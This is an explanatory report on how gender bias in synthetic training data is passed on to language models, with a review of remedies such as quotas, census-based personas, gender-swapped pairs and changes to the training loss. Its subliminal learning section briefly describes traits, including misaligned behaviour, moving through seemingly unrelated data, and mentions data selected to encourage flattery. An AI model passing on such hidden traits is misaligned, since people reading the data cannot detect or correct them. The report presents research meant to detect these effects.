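$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

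where $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so what the model learns depends on how the two differ.

Suppose women are 40 per cent of the engineers in the preferred answers and 20 per cent in the rejected ones (invented figures), and the model currently makes half its engineers women. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers would lower that share towards 40 per cent. Preference training on the pairs would tend to raise it, because "she" appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues propose this explanation for the first OLMo, whose rejected answers favoured men more than its preferred answers did.

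An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows how much the pairing of preferred and rejected answers can matter, though it measured ability, not gender bias. When the developers fine-tuned an early version of their model on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers as the preferred half of each pair, with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, the score rose to 72.9. Because the Qwen3 32B answers were the same in both cases, counting the words in them could not have predicted both results.

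Many of the preference pairs for the finished Olmo 3 model also favor an answer from Qwen3 32B over one from Qwen3 0.6B. If the larger model writes about women more often than the smaller one, Olmo 3 would learn to do so too, even though nobody selected the answers for gender. Researchers could check this by counting mentions of women and men in the preferred and rejected answers of the published pairs.

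The published dataset for reinforcement learning has even less to count, because it consists mainly of prompts and the model writes its own answers during training.

### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a generator to love owls, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before this training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that the effect is most consistent when the generator and the model trained on its output derive from the same model.

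Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a geometric reason for this. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the shared starting model. Acquiring the trait moves the generator a distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $d$ of length 1, to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$. Training on the generator's numbers then changes the downstream model by $u$, and its squared distance from the generator changes by

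$$\|u\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\, u \cdot d.$$

If $u$ points even partly in the direction $d$ and is small enough, the result is negative, which means the downstream model has moved closer to the generator. It can pick up the trait this way even though it was trained only on an unrelated task. If the two models started from different parameters, there is no reason to expect the same movement to produce the same trait.

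Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers carry the trait through their meaning. For example, a model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy version as both generator and downstream model. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if the trait travelled through meaning. They infer that accidental quirks of the shared parameters play a key role. If so, reading the data or counting its words would reveal nothing about the trait.

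The standard demonstrations involve arbitrary preferences, not gender. Hadley and Gultepe used animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used animals, colours, patterns and art styles. Hatami and colleagues used animals and facial features, including beards and eyewear, and increased how often the model chose a target animal by up to about 10 percentage points. A preference for beards overlaps with gender, but they didn't test whether the model treated women and men differently. Hu and colleagues cite other work in which models passed on attitudes towards politicians and misaligned behaviour, so the effect isn't limited to trivial traits. But the effect is unreliable, since giving the generator its trait through a prompt in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

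Standard subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for Olmo 3's shift towards women, because models from other families wrote its fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues report, however, that transfer is possible between models that don't share parameters when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as post-training prompts do. The effect could more easily have occurred in Proskurina and colleagues' restarting experiments, where the model that wrote the text descended from the one that trained on it. It could not occur when a model trains on its own unaltered output, because $\varepsilon$ is then zero.

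Hu and colleagues also developed a method for finding hidden traits in a dataset. It searches for the instruction that would make the dataset most probable if the model received it, then has the model put that instruction into words. In 18 of 20 trials with number lists, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The method also recovered traits from a real preference dataset, after the researchers had selected examples that encouraged flattery or misaligned behaviour. They did not look for gender, but researchers could run the same search on Olmo 3's published data.

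### What only retraining can show

Public training data lets researchers find differences that match a change in the model, but several things change at every training stage. Thaler and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events, since women became more common in the model's writing after it was trained on pairs in which the rejected answers leaned further towards men than the chosen ones. But the chosen and rejected answers also differed in quality, length and style, any of which could have affected how the model wrote about people.

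To isolate the effect of gender, researchers could repeat the preference training on pairs edited so that women and men appear equally often in both the accepted and the rejected answers, changing nothing else and using several random seeds. If the share of women still rose as much, the original imbalance between accepted and rejected answers would not be the cause.

*Olmo 3* describes training runs that would help trace gender bias to particular data. To choose fine-tuning data, the developers trained one model on a basic mixture of 100,000 examples and others on the same mixture plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category, such as chat, safety or science. They compared the models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Researchers could ask the same models for life stories to see which category raises the share of women, then edit that category and train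 again.

Fine-tuning might make female characters more likely even without gendered text. It might teach the model to write polished, sympathetic profiles, a style the base model might already associate with women. Researchers could test this by removing every example that contains a gendered word and repeating the fine-tuning. If the odds of a female character still doubled, counting gendered words could not have revealed the cause.

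## Trials of ways to reduce the bias passed on

A developer can try to reduce gender bias in synthetic training data without knowing which examples would cause it, by controlling gender in the prompts, editing or discarding the generated text, or changing how the downstream model trains on it. Controlling gender in the prompts mainly changes the mix of genders in the data, because the generator still determines how each person is described. Editing the text can also change those descriptions. Changing the training leaves the generator as it was and is meant to limit how much bias the downstream model learns from the text.

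### Setting gender before generation

A developer who wants biographies of 300 female and 300 male nurses can write 300 prompts for each gender. For larger datasets, a program called a sampler can randomly draw each person's gender, age and occupation in proportions the developer sets, then insert them into the prompt. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's software for building synthetic datasets, recommends samplers over asking a model to "be diverse", partly because the developer can then compare the finished data with the intended mix. Random draws can miss that mix. The share of women among 600 nurses drawn at even odds has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so fixed quotas are safer for small datasets.

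Quality checks can undo the balance. In one NVIDIA project, which generated database queries, the checks rejected about 68 per cent of 300,000 candidates. Suppose biographies of women pass such checks at a rate $a_W$ and biographies of men at a rate $a_M$. To end up with equal numbers, the developer must make women this share of the candidates:

$$\frac{a_M}{a_W + a_M}.$$

With invented pass rates of 30 per cent for women and 34 per cent for men, men's share of the accepted texts is 53 per cent. To find the two rates, the developer has to count both rejected and accepted texts, which the NVIDIA report also advises.

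Choosing a temperature that makes the text more realistic is not enough. Proskurina and colleagues had their model continue human biographies at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. The continuations were closest to human ones at 0.6 and 0.9, and at 0.9 their vocabulary was about as varied as in the human ones. They therefore used 0.9 for their training experiments, but the gap between women and men still widened.

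### Drawing people from census statistics

A developer can also give the sampler real population figures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) introduces an open dataset of 6 million short persona descriptions, six for each of a million invented American adults. The personas cover more than 560 occupations, and NVIDIA says they are aligned with figures from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

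NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains how the company builds such datasets. A statistical model based on census tables draws a linked set of facts about each person, including sex, age, education and occupation. A separate step draws scores for five personality traits. A language model receives these facts and scores with the person's name, and writes about their background, skills, career goals and hobbies. A further request turns that material into the final descriptions.

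The statistics therefore determine the mix of people, and a language model that knows each person's sex writes the description. Personality scores come from the same distribution for everyone, which limits one kind of stereotype because women do not start out more agreeable than men. NVIDIA also instructs the model to "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences". That may do little, since a request for gender neutrality changed almost nothing in the Bocconi researchers' résumé experiment. Comparing the goals and skills of women and men with the same occupation, age and education would test this.

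In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) compared several of NVIDIA's persona datasets with official statistics. In the Korean dataset, the overall split between women and men was almost exactly right, but the split within occupations was not. Women are 9.7 per cent of Korea's plant and machine operators but 29.3 per cent of the personas in those jobs. They are 52.8 per cent of clerical workers but 40.9 per cent of the clerical personas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the link between sex and occupation was 0.209 in the personas and 0.362 in the official figures. The size of that shortfall depends on how job titles are grouped, but a shortfall remained when Bae sorted many of the titles by hand.

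The American dataset had larger errors for some jobs. Women's share of construction labourers was 46.5 percentage points too high and 12.5 times the census figure, which implies about 51 per cent instead of 4. Their share of software developers was 18.5 points too high, and their share of customer service representatives was 26 points too low.

The reason is unclear. In *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), which describes an extended version, NVIDIA says it assumes that occupation does not depend on location once education, age and sex are known, which implies that sex does affect occupation. For the Korean dataset, NVIDIA states that sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation independently, which could weaken the link between sex and occupation. Bae does not treat the direction of the errors as evidence of fairness or unfairness, because a deliberate attempt to counter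 stereotypes would produce the same numbers as a poor statistical model.

These errors could spread because other developers build on the personas. According to *NeMo Data Designer*, the Allen Institute for AI used the American personas to generate about 220,000 examples for each fine-tuning mixture of Olmo 3's reasoning models. In NVIDIA's own chat and tool-use data, the persona represents the user who asks the question, so a representative set of personas does not determine whom the model writes about in its answers.

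### Gender-swapped pairs and filters

After generation, a developer can add a gender-swapped copy of each text in one of two ways. Swapping the gender in the prompt and asking for a new text makes women and men equally common, but the generator can still describe them differently. Swapping the names, pronouns and other gender words in the finished text makes every career appear once with a woman and once with a man.

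Adding a gender-swapped copy of each finished text equalizes how women and men are described, as well as their numbers. Suppose a generator writes about 240 women nurses and 60 men, and calls 30 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men caring. After the swapped copies are added, there are 300 of each, and 26 per cent of both groups are called caring. A program that could identify gender in 81 per cent of the Bocconi researchers' scrubbed résumés would do no better than chance on a scrubbed set of perfect pairs, because each text would appear twice with opposite labels.

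It is hard to make pairs of texts that differ only in gender. Replacing "she" with "he" is easy, but the swapped text may still mention maternity leave or the first woman to lead a department. Swapping can also make medical records false. It works better for texts about invented careers than for texts in which gender affects the facts.

Kattamuri and colleagues compared swapped pairs with a filter in their experiment on repeated prompting. They paired each gendered instruction with its opposite, such as "male nurse" with "female nurse". The filter removed instructions that scored above 0.4 on their rule-based measure of stereotypes. As a control, they added neutral instructions until the dataset was as large as the paired one. The columns show the starting level of bias, and lower scores are better.

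| Method | Low | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Swapped pairs | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Neutral instructions added | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Pairs cut the average score by 91 per cent, and the control makes it unlikely that the extra text alone was responsible. But most of the fall came from the set with the lowest starting bias, which had the highest score without a remedy. The set with the highest starting bias already had a low score, and its reduction was only 32 per cent. The average of the percentage reductions for the three sets is 75 per cent.

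The paper calls this a downstream score, but it comes from the simple classifier that predicts gender associations from embeddings, not from a language model trained on the text. So the result doesn't show that pairs would make a fine-tuned language model fairer.

The score may not even measure description. The classifier is a logistic regression, and the average probability that such a classifier predicts over its own training texts equals the actual share of the category:

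$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i = w,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that text $i$ is "female" and $w$ is the share of texts with that label. If the researchers averaged the probabilities of "male" and "female" before taking the difference between them, the score is simply $|1 - 2w|$. A score of 0.424 would then mean a 71–29 split between the labels, and 0.005 an almost even one. Pairs would produce that result automatically, however differently the texts described women and men.

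The paper doesn't specify the order of averaging, but this reading would explain why pairs lowered the downstream score even though the texts associated with women and men appeared to move further apart on the embedding measure. That apparent increase in distance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80), so the two results may not conflict.

The filter lowered the score by 43 per cent for the low set, doubled it for the medium set and left it unchanged for the high set. Kattamuri and colleagues suggest that filtering removed useful texts and reduced variety. A filter against stereotypes can also unbalance a dataset. For example, if it discards every text that pairs "she" with "nurse", the only nurses left with a stated gender are men.

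### Changing the training

Li and colleagues left the generator's output in the training data and tried three ways to reduce its effect. The simplest was to put a warning such as "The following text may contain bias" before each generated text, without changing composition or description. They hoped the model would use its existing knowledge of bias to treat the text with caution.

The masking method replaced names with a placeholder, "he" and "she" with "they", and gendered nouns with neutral ones. This removed explicit gender from the generated text but left the rest of the description unchanged.

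The remaining method added a term to the training penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's last-layer embedding of a question and its answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The term is the squared distance between the average embedding of the human-written examples and that of the generated ones. It pushes the model to represent the two kinds of text similarly.

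The results depended on the task and on the bias ratio. The table covers the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Recognising women's professions | Salaries | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Best overall, but weak at 5% for comparison prompts that state gender | Helped at every ratio for neutral, stated-gender and name-cued prompts | Helped modestly, only at 5% |
| Masking | Helped least | Weak at higher ratios, especially for stated-gender prompts | Weak at higher ratios |
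| Added loss | Strong for neutral prompts and for comparisons that state gender | Best, with gains in nearly all cases | Best, with clear gains at 5, 10 and 20% |

At a bias ratio of 5 per cent, all three methods improved salaries and hiring for neutral prompts. At 50 per cent, the added loss did not fully repair the damage from name-cued prompts or prompts that combined gender with age and culture. Li and colleagues also tried the warning and masking on GPT-4o-mini, where generated text had lowered men's salaries and share of hires. Both methods raised men's salaries in almost every case. Masking also raised men's share of hires, but a gap between women and men remained.

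#### Why masking disappoints

Li and colleagues think masking removes useful context and misses bias that doesn't depend on explicit words. The Bocconi résumés support the second point, since their wording still revealed gender after the researchers deleted the obvious clues.

Masking also makes the generated text less like the test data. The downstream model trains on text that calls people "they" and replaces their names with a placeholder, then has to recognise the professions of people with names and gendered pronouns. Masking left no imbalance in the numbers of women and men, because the human half of the data was balanced and the masked half stated no gender. The weak results of masking therefore suggest that something else in the generated text caused more of the harm than unequal numbers did.

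#### How strong the results are

The added loss compares only the overall averages of human-written and generated text, so it can fall to zero while a gender difference remains. Suppose one number in the embedding measures how caring a person sounds. In the human-written text, women and men both average 0.15. In the generated text, women average 0.30 and men 0.10, so with equal numbers of each the overall average is 0.20. Lowering every generated value by 0.05 makes the overall averages match, but generated women still score 0.20 higher than generated men. Matching the averages separately for women and for men would remove that difference.

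The warning appears only before generated text, so it may work because it marks which examples a machine wrote, rather than because it mentions bias. The model could learn the human and machine styles separately and rely on the human style when the test contains no warning. Training with a meaningless label, such as "The following text is from folder B", would show whether the mention of bias matters.

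Li and colleagues' selection of results also favours the remedies. For recognising professions and for hiring, they present the four kinds of prompt that had done the most harm. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so a new training run would tend to improve them even if the remedy were useless. The reported p-values are 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the added loss. A common correction for testing three methods lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and none of the p-values is below that.

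### Text written to reduce bias

A developer can also add text meant to teach fairer behaviour. For *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built about 8,000 short dialogues for preference training. They started from sexist sentences in existing datasets and passages about gender from five books. GPT-3.5 turned each into a user's question and an unbiased answer. A Llama 2 model without safety training then answered the same question, and its answer was used as the rejected response in the pair.

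Three people checked a sample of GenderAlign and found that 99.7 per cent of the preferred answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4 per cent of the rejected ones were biased. Many pairs therefore teach the model to prefer a better answer rather than a less biased one. Human judges and three language models ranked Llama 2 models trained on GenderAlign as less biased than models trained on an older public dataset of harmless answers. The questions they used were held out from GenderAlign, which favours the models trained on it. The GenderAlign models also did better on two separate tests of gender bias.

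The questions in GenderAlign often ask the model to agree with a sexist claim, such as that women naturally belong in the kitchen. A model can learn to reject such claims and still make every nurse in its stories a woman. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found a similar limit in a newer model, Olmo 3, whose ranking of occupations stayed stereotyped through every stage of post-training.

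Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, removed gender from human-written text instead of generating new text. They listed 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, such as "fireman" and "firefighter", and used software to replace "he" and "she" with "they". They then fine-tuned three small models on about half a million words and word-pieces of the edited text. The models stereotyped less overall. The method avoids the expense of generating text, but it can make the meaning ambiguous. In one of their examples, "He told newsmen" becomes "They told reporters", which could refer to one person or several.

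More recent work shows that rewording text does not by itself reduce bias. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples from one test of stereotypes and tested them on another. They trained some versions on the original examples and others on machine-written paraphrases. The versions trained on paraphrases chose stereotyped answers about gender more often in five of six comparisons. The researchers hoped that the paraphrases would reduce bias, but they asked only for rewording, not for less biased text. They also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and BERT, so the study is only minor evidence about newer methods.

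### Equal numbers, workforce shares or no gender

Every remedy that changes the data's composition needs a target, and researchers disagree about what that target should be. Li and colleagues balanced their human-written data equally. Van der Linden and colleagues compared models with the American workforce, and NVIDIA set out to match the population. Bartl and Leavy removed gender where it seemed irrelevant.

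Matching the workforce's gender shares suits data that stands in for a real population, such as simulated survey respondents. For general training data, it has two drawbacks. First, it provides few examples of rare groups. If women are 4 per cent of construction labourers, a set of 600 labourers' biographies includes only 24 women, too few to show much variety. Second, models tend to exaggerate uneven shares. If a downstream model learns the 4 per cent exactly and a single word determines the person's gender, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces women's share to about 1 per cent, whereas a 50 per cent share would stay the same at any temperature.

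Official statistics also omit some people. NVIDIA notes that the Census Bureau has no comprehensive figures on gender as distinct from sex, so NVIDIA's personas are all male or female. A target of equal numbers of women and men also leaves out non-binary people unless the developer sets a share for them.

Using equal numbers of women and men can make the data less realistic. A model trained on it may write about a building site where half the labourers are women, which would be wrong in a simulation of the current workforce. Equal numbers also make the way women are described more important. The developer now needs 300 women labourers instead of 24, and if the generator writes about overcoming barriers in a male trade when the prompt specifies a woman, the dataset will contain hundreds of such stories. Swapping the gender in ordinary biographies of men avoids this.

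A model trained on text that leaves gender out won't learn from it that nurses are women, but it won't learn that they can be men either. When a user later asks for a story with a named nurse, the model has to rely on what it learned earlier. Neutral text is also hard to write in French or German, and if every character is "they", readers can't tell a non-binary character from one whose gender the writer left out.

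For most general training data, equal numbers of women and men seem the best default. The main argument for matching workforce shares is accuracy, but developers can teach those facts more efficiently through direct questions and answers, such as how many nurses are women, than through invented characters. They can leave gender out where it is irrelevant and the text reads naturally without it.

### A check for one dataset

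Suppose a developer plans to combine 1,800 generated biographies with 1,800 human-written ones. All the results below are invented.

The developer starts with neutral prompts for occupations that range from mostly male to mostly female. Twenty prompt wordings with 20 texts each give 400 texts per occupation. Adding wordings improves the estimate more than collecting extra texts from the existing wordings.

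The next step is to count women, men and people without a stated gender in each occupation, and to check about 200 of the labels by hand.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Neither | Wordings that gave only one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 372 | 12 | 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Software engineer | 236 | 140 | 24 | 5 of 20 |
| Carpenter | 2 | 390 | 8 | 18 of 20 |

The nurses and carpenters are not balanced by gender, although the totals, 610 women and 542 men, are fairly balanced. The developer therefore uses quotas to generate 900 biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, then makes a gender-swapped copy of each biography.

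To test the gender-swapped copies, the developer deletes names, pronouns and other gender words and trains a simple program to predict the person's gender. The program is right 74 per cent of the time on the 900 originals, so the generator describes women and men differently. On the pairs of originals and copies, it should be right 50 per cent of the time. A higher figure means that the swap missed clues such as "maternity leave". Both texts in a pair must be used for training, or both for testing. Otherwise the program may match a test text to its counterpart in the training data and predict the counterpart's gender, which lowers its accuracy and hides the missed clues.

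The last step is to train the downstream model, because measures of the text can't show how the model will treat people. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiments, perplexity improved while the gap between women and men grew, so it can't replace this test. The developer trains the same model on three datasets of 3,600 examples, five times on each with different random seeds, and measures the typical equal-opportunity gap on human biographies that the model hasn't seen.

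| Training data | Average gap | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 11.8 points | 10.9 to 12.9 |
| Half human, half generated, with each generated text used twice | 15.2 points | 13.9 to 16.4 |
| Half human, half gender-swapped pairs | 12.3 points | 11.2 to 13.5 |

The two datasets with generated text contain the same 900 careers, the same amount of repetition and equal numbers of women and men. They differ only in whether the second copy of each career changes the person's gender, so the 2.9-point difference comes from how the generator described women and men.

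Measuring the gender gap in a single occupation reliably requires a larger test set. Li and colleagues used 150 biographies of women and 150 of men per occupation. At an accuracy of about 83 per cent, the difference in accuracy between women and men in one occupation has a standard error of 4.3 points. With 1,000 biographies of each, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

A model can recognise professions fairly and still write about only one gender or prefer some applicants, so the developer should also send the original neutral prompts to the trained models and repeat a hiring test with many names. If the gap had stayed near 15 points with swapped pairs, more gender balancing would be unlikely to help. The developer would then test whether the gap came from the style of the generated text or the loss of human examples, starting with a model trained on the 1,800 human biographies alone.
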